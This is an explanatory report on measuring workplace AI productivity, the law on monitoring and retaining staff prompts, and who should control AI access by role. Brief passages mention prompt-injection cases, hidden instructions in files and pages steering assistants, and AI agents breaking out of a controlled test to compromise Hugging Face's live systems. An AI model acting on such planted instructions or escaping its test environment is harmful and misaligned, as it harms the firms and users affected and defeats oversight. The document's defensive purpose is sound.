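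METR thinks these problems probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this view some support. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind they were withholding.

Better tools and more practice with them probably explain much of the shift between the two studies. The selection problems are a poor explanation because they would tend to hide a speed-up. But the results for the returning developers are too imprecise to show how much changed.

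### Trials with office workers

The UK government evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot in three overlapping trials from autumn 2024 to spring 2025. The Government Digital Service's trial covered 20,000 staff in 12 organizations. Two of these also published their own evaluations, the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

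| Trial | Evidence | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government Digital Service | Survey of 7,115 users | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | Non-users, with adjustments for job, demographics and attitudes to AI | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | One-week diaries from 32% of those asked, plus interviews and observed tasks | A few colleagues without Copilot | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |

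The 26-minute figure is based on answers from people who chose a range for the time they saved, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. Only about 36% of licence holders answered. If all the others had saved no time, the average would be about 9 minutes, so the result depends heavily on whether the people who answered were typical.

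The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by surveying non-users. But it gave out licences first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues, and took no measurements before the trial. Adjusting for attitudes to AI removes some, but probably not all, of the difference between keen users and other staff. The 19-minute saving is also hard to interpret. It looks more like an average across eight tasks than a daily total, because the department reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails.

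Unlike the other evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade's counted time as lost if a user threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff, and the two groups were similarly satisfied.

Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in productivity, but the evaluators interviewed only six of them. Computing's headline, *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, is accurate. A trial this small could easily have missed a real improvement.

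All three trials used the same product at about the same time, so differences in method and in the work people did probably explain most of their disagreement. The contrast with METR's first experiment is harder to explain because both the tasks and the method differed. METR timed difficult work on code that the developers already knew well, while civil servants estimated their savings on emails and meeting summaries. Copilot may have helped with those tasks, but the developers' mistaken impressions are a good reason to be cautious about the 26-minute estimate.

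None of these trials tested the agents that companies use now, so their figures are a poor guide to current tools, but their lessons about measurement still apply.

### Measuring agents in 2026

Agents make time a less useful measure, because people start doing things they would never have done by hand. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard adds little value if a simple chart would have been enough. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. Respondents estimated a median speed gain of about three times, but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times.

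Epoch AI tried to avoid self-reports by studying changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced code that would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. This method doesn't measure whether anyone needed the code, and it depends on the models' estimates being right.

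Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

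### How OpenAI measures its own use

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how its own researchers use agents. The most recent are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Type of task | Period | Success rate |
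| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

The differences between types of task are the most useful part for another company, because an overall average would hide them. Suppose a task takes 3 hours by hand, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and a person has to redo every failure from the start. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating the task saves

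3*p* − 0.5 hours on average.

At 79% that is almost 1.9 hours, and at 25% it is 15 minutes, not counting the cost of tokens. The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every failure.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These amounts are based on customer list prices, not on what the computing cost OpenAI. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* documents this growth, which OpenAI says can reflect a move to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave, as well as more activity. At the invented firm, a salesperson's eight-hour day costs $480, so few of its tasks could justify spending on this scale.

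OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer among 101 people was 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This shows that they value the agents highly, but the choice was hypothetical, and people can misjudge what a tool does for them. Some interviewees complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

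These figures have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much research the same people would have done without agents. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October. The success rates could therefore have doubled partly because researchers learned what agents are good at. The rates also exclude the time people spent checking work or recovering from failures.

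In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said that more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left uncertain cases out of the results. If agents fail more often in uncertain cases than in clear ones, the published success rates are too high.

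The September report also tracks requests for technical help, a measure other companies could copy. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. A drop in requests is closer to a real benefit than a rise in token use, because it frees the time of the people who used to answer. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another support channel staffed by people.

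Anthropic measures the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because the two companies use different measures. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, and a company should check this kind of self-grading against human labels.

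METR came closer to measuring a business result when it estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On clearly defined tasks, they were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR had no comparable company working without AI to compare Anthropic with, so it had to infer the cause from other evidence.

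## What limits apply to watching staff and keeping their prompts?

Employers in Europe and the US may usually monitor how staff use company AI tools, but European law restricts what employers record, who reads it and how long they keep it. Most companies have no general duty to store the text of prompts, and any text they store can end up in a lawsuit. A sensible default is to keep metadata for months and text for weeks, and to let investigators read the text only when something has gone wrong.

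Suppose a newspaper learns that the invented firm is about to close its Lyon office. Fifteen people knew of the plan, and the quickest way to look for the source would be to read everything they typed into the assistant that month. Those prompts might also show that one person had asked how to word a request for sick leave and another had drafted a complaint about the head of security. They would also contain contracts and passwords, as did the chats and traces stolen from the supplier to Notion and Cursor.

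### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an ordinary office AI assistant because a prompt linked to a login is personal data about the employee who wrote it. Article 5 requires the firm to specify its purpose before collecting the data. If the firm stores prompts to investigate leaks, a sales manager generally can't use them later to decide who gets a bonus.

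The firm also needs a legal basis. Consent rarely works, because an employee can't freely refuse her employer, so companies mostly rely on their legitimate interest in security. The recording must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests of staff must not outweigh the firm's. Full capture is hard to defend on both points. If recipients and file names would be enough to trace most leaks, the firm has to explain why it also needs every word that 2,000 people type. It could more easily justify storing the emails an agent sends to outsiders.

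The GDPR allows a firm to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. It doesn't set a number of days, so the firm has to choose a period and be able to justify it. Employees can also ask for a copy of their data, including stored prompts.

These limits apply even when a company bans personal use. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on a work chat account, then dismissed him. The engineer knew about the company's ban on personal use. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

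Metadata is personal data too. In 2024, Italy's data protection authority advised employers to keep the metadata of staff emails for no more than about 21 days unless they follow a special procedure, such as reaching an agreement with a union. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork's events include each user's email address even when a company turns off content capture.

The UK has kept largely the same rules. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. The regulator tells employers to explain to staff what they monitor and why, use the least intrusive method that works, and assess the risks in advance where monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights. It limits covert monitoring to exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime.

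### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds far fewer obligations for companies using an office assistant than many summaries suggest. Its rules on logs and notice to workers cover "high-risk" systems, which in employment are those used for tasks such as choosing job applicants, deciding on promotions or evaluating staff. These rules therefore do not cover an assistant that drafts renewal offers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Companies that use AI systems, including ordinary assistants, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog.

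Once the high-risk duties apply, an employer will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. It will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. According to the text of Article 26 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this duty covers only logs under the employer's control, and it applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs are records of events, so the duty does not require the employer to keep every conversation.

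A monitoring tool can be high-risk even if the assistant it monitors is not. If the invented firm bought an AI system that analysed prompts and gave each employee a trustworthiness score, it would probably count as a system that evaluates workers' behaviour. A detector that only flags card numbers probably would not, because it assesses the text rather than the person.

### Works councils in Germany

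The AI Act lets member states and collective agreements protect workers further, as the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. Germany already does this through section 87 of its Works Constitution Act, which gives works councils, which staff elect, a say in introducing technical systems meant to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any system capable of such monitoring. An assistant that logs prompts by user is clearly capable of it, so a company with a works council needs an agreement with the council before launching one. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

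The Hamburg Labour Court reached a different result in January 2024 for a company that let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer could not see what staff typed, so the court found no monitoring that required the works council's consent. The reasoning is sound, but it makes private accounts the easiest arrangement to introduce, even though they are the least secure. A company that wants staff on approved accounts should therefore involve the council early and offer to limit who can read the logs.

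### Recordkeeping at US financial firms

Some financial companies must keep certain communications for years. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. A separate rule requires investment advisers to keep many written communications, such as those about recommendations, for five years.

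If a broker's agent emails a client, the firm has to keep the email. A prompt asking the assistant to tidy up the broker's notes is harder to classify. The rule covers communications sent and received, and it is unclear whether text typed into software counts, so a cautious broker-dealer will keep the prompt. The invented firm sells a product and is not a broker, so neither rule applies to it.

| Rule | Does it apply to an ordinary office assistant? | Main duty |
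| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR and its UK counterpart | Yes | State a purpose, record only what it requires, tell staff, delete on time |
| AI Act, literacy | Yes | Support staff in learning to use AI |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, unless the company uses it for purposes such as hiring or evaluating staff | From December 2, 2027: notify workers, keep logs for at least six months |
| German Works Constitution Act | Yes, if there is a works council and the employer can monitor use | Reach an agreement before launch |
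| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Only at broker-dealers | Keep business communications for at least three years |

### How AI conversations become evidence

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including AI conversations. A company must preserve these documents and suspend routine deletion once it knows or should know that they may matter to a case, even before any demand arrives. If it loses electronic evidence it should have kept, a court can order measures to repair the harm. If it meant to deprive the other side of that evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable.

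The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and sought ChatGPT's logs to show how often the chatbot reproduced them. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but on May 13, 2025, the court ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had objected in January that users request deletion and privacy laws around the world provide for it, according to the order by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025).

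Under the order, an employee who pasted a contract into a personal account that June could not have removed OpenAI's copy with the common remedy of deleting the chat. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. The settlement that ended it also excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. In October 2025, OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September of that year, with access limited to a small legal and security team, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

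A company that keeps logs may later be ordered to hand them over. The news organizations suing OpenAI first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI resisted handing over the full sample, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the production orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that the magistrate judge had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He gave users' privacy less weight than the privacy interests in a wiretapping case OpenAI had cited, because users had typed the conversations into ChatGPT voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins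 Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Business customers fared differently depending on their plan:

| Account | Covered by the 2025 preservation order? | In the 20 million sample? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (later called Business) | Yes | No |
| API, ordinary terms | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI stored nothing | No |
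| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

OpenAI had to keep chats that staff had deleted, even for a small company on the Team plan, which is a paid business product. Enterprise customers were exempt because OpenAI told the court that it does not have possession, custody or control of Enterprise logs, according to the News Plaintiffs (2026) in their request for sanctions. Their prompts are still not immune from discovery. By OpenAI's reasoning, someone who wants a company's prompts would demand them from the company. If a customer sued the invented firm over a renewal offer, the salesperson's conversations about that offer would be an obvious request.

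In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations and for misstating its ability to search them. OpenAI replied in August that the organizations had mischaracterized events and routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows the case, listed no ruling on the request by late November. Written arguments on whether ChatGPT's outputs infringe copyright run until December 18, and the judge has not decided whether training on the articles was fair use.

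### The case for recording everything and the case against

Security staff argue that they can't investigate what they didn't record. Some attacks also become visible only across many requests, which is the reason Anthropic gave in August 2026 when it began to require 30 days' retention from business customers who use its most capable models. It expected the decision to be unpopular. A full record can also clear an employee, such as the accountant in the earlier example whose agent followed a hidden instruction.

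Worker and privacy advocates answer that a record collected for security rarely stays with the security team. A manager who wants to dismiss someone will ask for it, and so will the other side in a lawsuit. They also argue that if employees know someone may read every word, they will stop asking the assistant about things they find difficult or embarrassing, which may be where they most need help.

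Evidence about monitoring AI prompts is scarce, so most of what researchers know comes from older forms of monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with about 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers were somewhat more stressed. Because it studied monitoring of how well people work, it does not show whether a security log has the same effect. In a 2023 survey for the UK regulator, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive, but the survey does not show how they would act if monitored.

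Staff can also take their questions to a personal account, as participants in the NIST workshops pointed out. If full capture at the invented firm drove 10% of prompts onto personal phones, the firm would no longer see 10,000 prompts a day. At the earlier rate of one in a thousand, ten of them would contain confidential data, and probably more, because people have the most reason to hide sensitive prompts. The firm could test this by introducing content capture in some departments first and checking whether managed laptops there send more traffic to personal AI accounts than those in other departments. This would miss prompts sent from phones.

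The security argument for monitoring is strongest for agents that can change records or send data out, and weakest for a general chat assistant. Agents can do more damage, and their tool calls contain fewer of an employee's private thoughts. A firm could reasonably capture text from these agents but only metadata from the chat assistant.

### Compromises and what they cost an investigator

By default, the firm records only metadata (times, tools, files and recipients) and replaces each employee's name with a code. A separate team holds the list that links codes to names. The data still counts as personal under the GDPR, but an engineer who browses it does not learn who did what. An investigator has to get the name from the separate team, and still can't read the employee's prompts.

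**Redaction before storage** means that software removes names, card numbers and passwords from the text before it reaches the log. Too much redaction can make the logs unusable. When OpenAI first tried to hand over the 20 million conversations, an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per log by the judge's count, and she called the result "unusable". OpenAI had to produce a version with fewer redactions five weeks later.

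The firm can preserve more of the evidence if it replaces each value with a consistent code. An investigator could then see that a prompt contained details of 300 different customers, or that the same password appeared in four conversations, without seeing the details or the password. The code should come from a hash that uses a secret key, because anyone could reverse an ordinary hash of a ten-digit phone number by quickly trying all ten billion possibilities. An investigator still can't tell which customers to notify until someone with the key matches the codes against the customer list.

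The separate text store described earlier needs its own logins and an encryption key that the monitoring system does not hold, so that a thief who breaks into the monitoring system gets no conversations. This slows the investigator, who has to request access and match text to traces across two systems. If the identifier linking a trace to its text is missing, she may never find the right conversation.

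**A company can allow investigators to read conversations only after an alarm and with a second person's approval.** The investigator names the account, the dates and the reason, and someone outside the security team, such as the data protection officer, approves or refuses. The system records the request and everything the investigator opens. Requiring approval for every alarm would be impractical with more than 1,000 a day, as in the earlier example. A reviewer could instead see just the flagged sentence, without a name, and need approval to open the rest of the conversation or identify its author.

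This limit hides leaks that the detector doesn't flag. It also rules out reading unflagged prompts to measure what the detector misses, unless the firm makes an exception for a small random sample, removes the names, and tells staff about it.

Keeping prompts for a shorter time can reduce how much a thief gets. At 100,000 prompts a day, a company holds 3 million prompts if it keeps them for 30 days and 36.5 million if it keeps them for a year. The agent traces that the attacker took from Cursor in October 2026 were mostly from 2025, so a 90-day limit would have deleted most of them before the theft.

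But investigators often start late. When Notion warned its customers on November 9, a customer that kept its own copies of prompts for 30 days could have searched them for passwords back to October 10, but would have had to guess what older prompts contained. A company should also be able to pause deletion for particular people when an alarm or a lawsuit requires it. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build such controls by user, region and product, because courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting evidence.

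A firm's limit on how long it keeps prompts does not bind its vendor. OpenAI is testing a way for vendors to store less, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or replies. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls.

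**Aggregate analysis without names.** Managers who want to know what staff use the assistant for don't need to read anyone's prompts. Clio, a system Anthropic's researchers described in 2024, uses a model to summarize each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries, and gives each group a general title. It then drops groups with too few people or conversations, so analysts see a topic such as "drafting renewal offers" and its size.

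The firm could do the same with a minimum of, say, 20 people per topic. It should also avoid publishing totals that reveal someone when compared. If 21 people in the Lyon office asked about stress leave in March and 20 did in April, after one colleague left, her coworkers can guess that she was one of the 21. This method is almost useless to an investigator, because a leak is usually the work of one person and the minimum group size removes any topic that only one person raised.

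## Who should decide which AI capabilities reach which staff?

Department heads should request AI capabilities for their staff and be accountable for the risk, within limits that the chief information security officer (CISO) sets for the whole company. The CISO should also be able to suspend any access immediately. This arrangement suits most companies better than having the CISO approve everything or a committee discuss every request.

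The decision is usually about individual capabilities rather than AI as a whole. For each role at the invented firm, someone has to decide whether the assistant can search the web, accept uploaded files, read from connected apps such as email, make changes in those apps, run code, or work as an agent. Someone also has to decide which data each capability can reach.

The combination of capabilities matters more than any single one. EchoLeak depended on an assistant that could read outside material, open confidential files and send data out. Web search is fairly safe in an assistant that can't open company files, as is file access in one that can't send data out. An employee who has web search and file access in the same session needs stricter limits.

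### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that removes many of the ways an attacker could get data out. OpenAI launched it for enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal and small business accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and most users do not need it.

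OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what it turns off or limits:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests to outside sites.
- It can't retrieve images from the web and may not show images in ordinary replies.
- Deep research, which runs long web investigations, and agent mode are off.
- Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing window.
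- ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, though users can still upload them.

In a managed workspace, an owner creates a Lockdown role and assigns people or groups to it. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that this role's restrictions override permissions granted by other roles. Suppose the invented firm's finance director has two ordinary roles, "All staff", which turns web search on, and "Board", which turns it off. She can still search, because a grant from one ordinary role is enough. If "Board" were a Lockdown role, she couldn't search, whatever her other roles granted. An owner would have to remove her from that role to lift the restriction.

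On personal and small business accounts, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so a small company with such an account depends on its staff to leave it on.

Lockdown Mode does not turn off every connected app in a managed workspace. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain, and OpenAI rates the risk of each kind:

| OpenAI's rating | Apps and actions | Example at the invented firm |
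| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | Searching with an unknown company's add-on |
| High | Writing through a trusted app where outsiders might see the result | Posting in a channel shared with customers |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app where only trusted people see the result | Saving a note in an internal folder |
| Medium | Reading from a trusted app, or from an index the administrator manages | Looking up a contract |

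OpenAI rates none of these actions as low risk. Even read-only access can supply the confidential text that then leaves by another route.

Lockdown Mode also does not stop hidden instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file from changing ChatGPT's answer. If a supplier hides text in its offer that makes the summary too favourable, the director may sign a worse contract even though no data leaves the firm. The setting does not change memory, training or conversation sharing, so the firm has to restrict shared links separately.

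The coding agent Codex keeps its existing network access when a company puts a developer in a Lockdown role. OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025) lists one role permission for using Codex and another for letting it reach the internet, and the company should check both.

OpenAI also labels some features of ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser "Elevated Risk" because current safeguards do not fully address their risks. The label does not block the feature. For example, the setting that gives Codex internet access carries the label, and the settings screen explains what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

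OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use. The invented firm should then review its own restriction rather than lift it automatically, because a feature that is safe enough for most users may still be unsuitable for someone handling unpublished accounts.

### Controls at Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

All three vendors let a company set access by group, but they differ in how finely the company can control actions and in their default settings.

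| Vendor | Useful control over actions | Default to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Allow, block or require approval for each tool in a connected app | Roles set to "All capabilities" gain new features automatically |
| Microsoft | Limit agents and web search to chosen users or groups | All staff can use agents, and web search is on for most customers |
| Google | Require confirmation before an automated flow shares data outside | Gemini Enterprise agents are on and can request any Workspace data |

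Anthropic has the most detailed controls of the three. In an example from Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, a role lets people search the project-tracking tool Jira but do nothing else there. The blocked tools are hidden from Claude. But someone with several roles gets every permission that any of them grants, so blocking a tool in one role has no effect if another allows it. To block a tool for everyone, the company has to use its organization-wide policy, which no role can exceed.

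Custom roles apply only to people whose account type is "Custom". Anthropic provides a view of each person's combined access that shows which role granted each permission. The firm should check this view for a few people in every department, because roles that are each correct can still combine to give the wrong access to someone who belongs to three groups.

Microsoft lets a company decide whether staff may install agents from Microsoft, from the company itself or from outside publishers. Microsoft warns that its agreements do not cover data that outside services process. When an employee leaves, administrators can transfer the employee's agents to their manager if the agents were built with one of Microsoft's tools. Each agent then has an owner, but the manager may not know what it does, so the company should suspend it until the manager has checked.

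Web search needs a separate decision. If a user asks Copilot about a possible acquisition of Fabrikam, Copilot may send Bing the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Microsoft removes the user's and their employer's identity from these queries, but its data protection addendum and its commitment to keep data within the EU do not cover them. Administrators can turn web search off when Copilot works with company files and leave it on otherwise. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Extends Its Ability to Control Copilot Processing* describes another option that stops the search only if the prompt contains a recognized type of sensitive data. This would work for a card number but could easily miss a planned acquisition.

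An "off" setting may also leave some access in place. According to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), turning off Drive, Google's file storage, as a source stops Gemini from searching it, but Gemini still reads any file the user names. Like Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery, the setting helps only against accidental discovery.

Google's defaults are broad, but its *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents* explains that a company can turn off agents in general and list the ones it wants as exceptions. The invented firm should start that way, because reviewing five agents that staff have asked for is much easier than reviewing every agent they might find.

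### Treating models as insiders

These settings control what an employee can ask an assistant to do, but an agent also needs limits of its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat models like insiders with access to important systems, because any capable insider can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, even without bad intentions.

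Nadella wants companies to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on a model's access and actions should sit outside the model, where it can't change them. Every important action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. No model should be the only check on its own work. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

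An agent should therefore not inherit all of its user's permissions. The invented firm's finance director can open the accounts, the payroll and her email, but an agent that books her meetings needs only her calendar. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) describes giving each new automated flow only the permissions it needs, plus an identifier that appears in the logs. Older flows don't have these limits yet, so the firm should rebuild any that handle confidential data.

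The comparison with employees is imperfect because the threat of dismissal doesn't deter a model, and one fault in a model can affect every agent that runs on it. But a company can put an agent through the same test a thousand times before giving it access, which it can't do with a new employee. Microsoft sells tools for identifying and restricting agents, so Nadella has a commercial interest in the argument, but the advice follows long-established security practice.

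### An access table for five roles

At the invented firm, all staff get the approved chat assistant without connected apps. The table shows what five roles get in addition.

| Role | Grants and reasons | Withheld | Owner and expiry | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive | File upload, to summarize board papers; read-only search of the board folder, to check past decisions; Lockdown Mode, because executives are likely targets | Live web, agents, write actions, public links to chats | Company secretary; June 30, 2027 | A researcher without access to board papers does the live web research |
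| Lawyer | File upload and read-only access to contracts, to compare clauses; web search in a separate mode without company files, to find laws and rulings | Agents, sending email | General counsel; June 30, 2027 | The general counsel can allow one more tool for one case, for 30 days |
| Developer | Coding agent and code execution in an isolated environment, to write and test software; internet access to listed sites, to read documentation | Customer data, passwords to live systems, publishing code | Head of engineering; March 31, 2027 | The head of engineering can add a site after a security check |
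| Support worker | Read access to the current customer's record, to answer questions; sending replies to that customer after approval, to save time | Web, bulk exports, other recipients | Head of support; March 31, 2027 | A supervisor handles the case without the agent |
| Analyst | Code execution without internet access, to run calculations; read-only customer data with codes instead of names, to find trends | Web, write actions, customers' names | Head of data; June 30, 2027 | The customer database's owner can release names for one project |

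Each role lacks at least one of the three things a leak requires, or has it only in a limited form. The support worker's agent reads messages from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions. But it can open only one customer's record and write only to that customer, so an attacker posing as a customer would get little beyond their own data.

The developer's access is the hardest to contain, because a coding agent reads outside material, works with confidential source code and has some internet access. A list of permitted sites reduces the risk, but it should exclude any site where strangers can post or collect data. Recent incidents justify this caution. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. O'Flaherty (2026) writes in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control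 of their own AI* that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases of this kind.

The two roles with write actions have earlier expiry dates. Access ends on the expiry date unless the owner renews it, so a forgotten grant lapses. The firm can do this by removing a role from a group when its grant expires. It should also check for grants made directly to individuals, which that removal would not end.

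A request for an exception should name the task, the data and the end date. The owner decides within two working days, and the CISO can refuse if granting it would break a company-wide limit. If five lawyers ask for the same exception in a month, the firm should change the role's permissions.

### The CISO, the business unit or a committee

People who want the CISO to decide point out that one person can see risks across departments. The sales department may not know that its new agent uses the same supplier as the legal department's. Security staff also know how attacks work, and someone has to be able to refuse a popular tool.

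Those who want the business unit to own the risk reply that the CISO can't judge what a tool is worth. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, similarly distinguishes capability from delegation. A brilliant analyst does not automatically get authority to sign for the company's money. Different people should decide what someone is able to do and what they may do on the company's behalf, and Neely wants an auditable register of delegation decisions. By that reasoning, the head of support should decide whether an agent may promise a refund, and the CISO should advise on how to stop it from promising too much.

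Whether the CISO or a sales manager decides, the decision-maker can have the wrong incentive. Suppose an AI agent would save the sales department $50,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 million leak. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the firm should approve the agent. But if the board judges the CISO only on incidents, the CISO has no reason to approve it. If the leak would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year and the firm should reject the agent. A sales manager whose budget doesn't bear that loss still has a reason to approve it, because the department would save $50,000.

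A joint committee can weigh both sides and include the legal department and staff representatives. For example, *Control 2.6* (2026), part of a setup guide to Copilot for financial firms, requires a governance committee to decide on web search before an administrator changes the setting. But committees are slow and take up staff time. If the invented firm gets 40 requests a month and six people spend 15 minutes on each, that takes 60 hours of staff time a month. Shared approval can also leave nobody feeling responsible for watching what happens next.

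The firm could therefore have a committee approve the access table twice a year and let the owners decide individual requests. Losses from an agent should count against the department that requested the agent. The CISO sets the company-wide limits, such as a ban on agents that can both read the whole customer database and write to any address.

The settings have to match this division. In ChatGPT Enterprise, owners can let a group's manager edit roles assigned to the group, but if several groups share a role, the edit affects all of them. In Anthropic's settings, anyone who can manage "Identity & Access" can expand their own access. A department head should therefore be able to approve a grant of access but not make the change, and the firm should log every change to a role.

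CISOs have reason to care how companies divide this authority. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, which the security vendor Trellix published in October. Of those surveyed, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, and 69% worried about their own liability. The article does not report how many said their authority had grown too.

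The survey also suggests that many CISOs would struggle as sole gatekeepers. Some 63% lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. The most common barrier to detecting incidents, named by 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring. CISOs who can't see how staff use a tool have little basis for deciding whether to give them more access to it.

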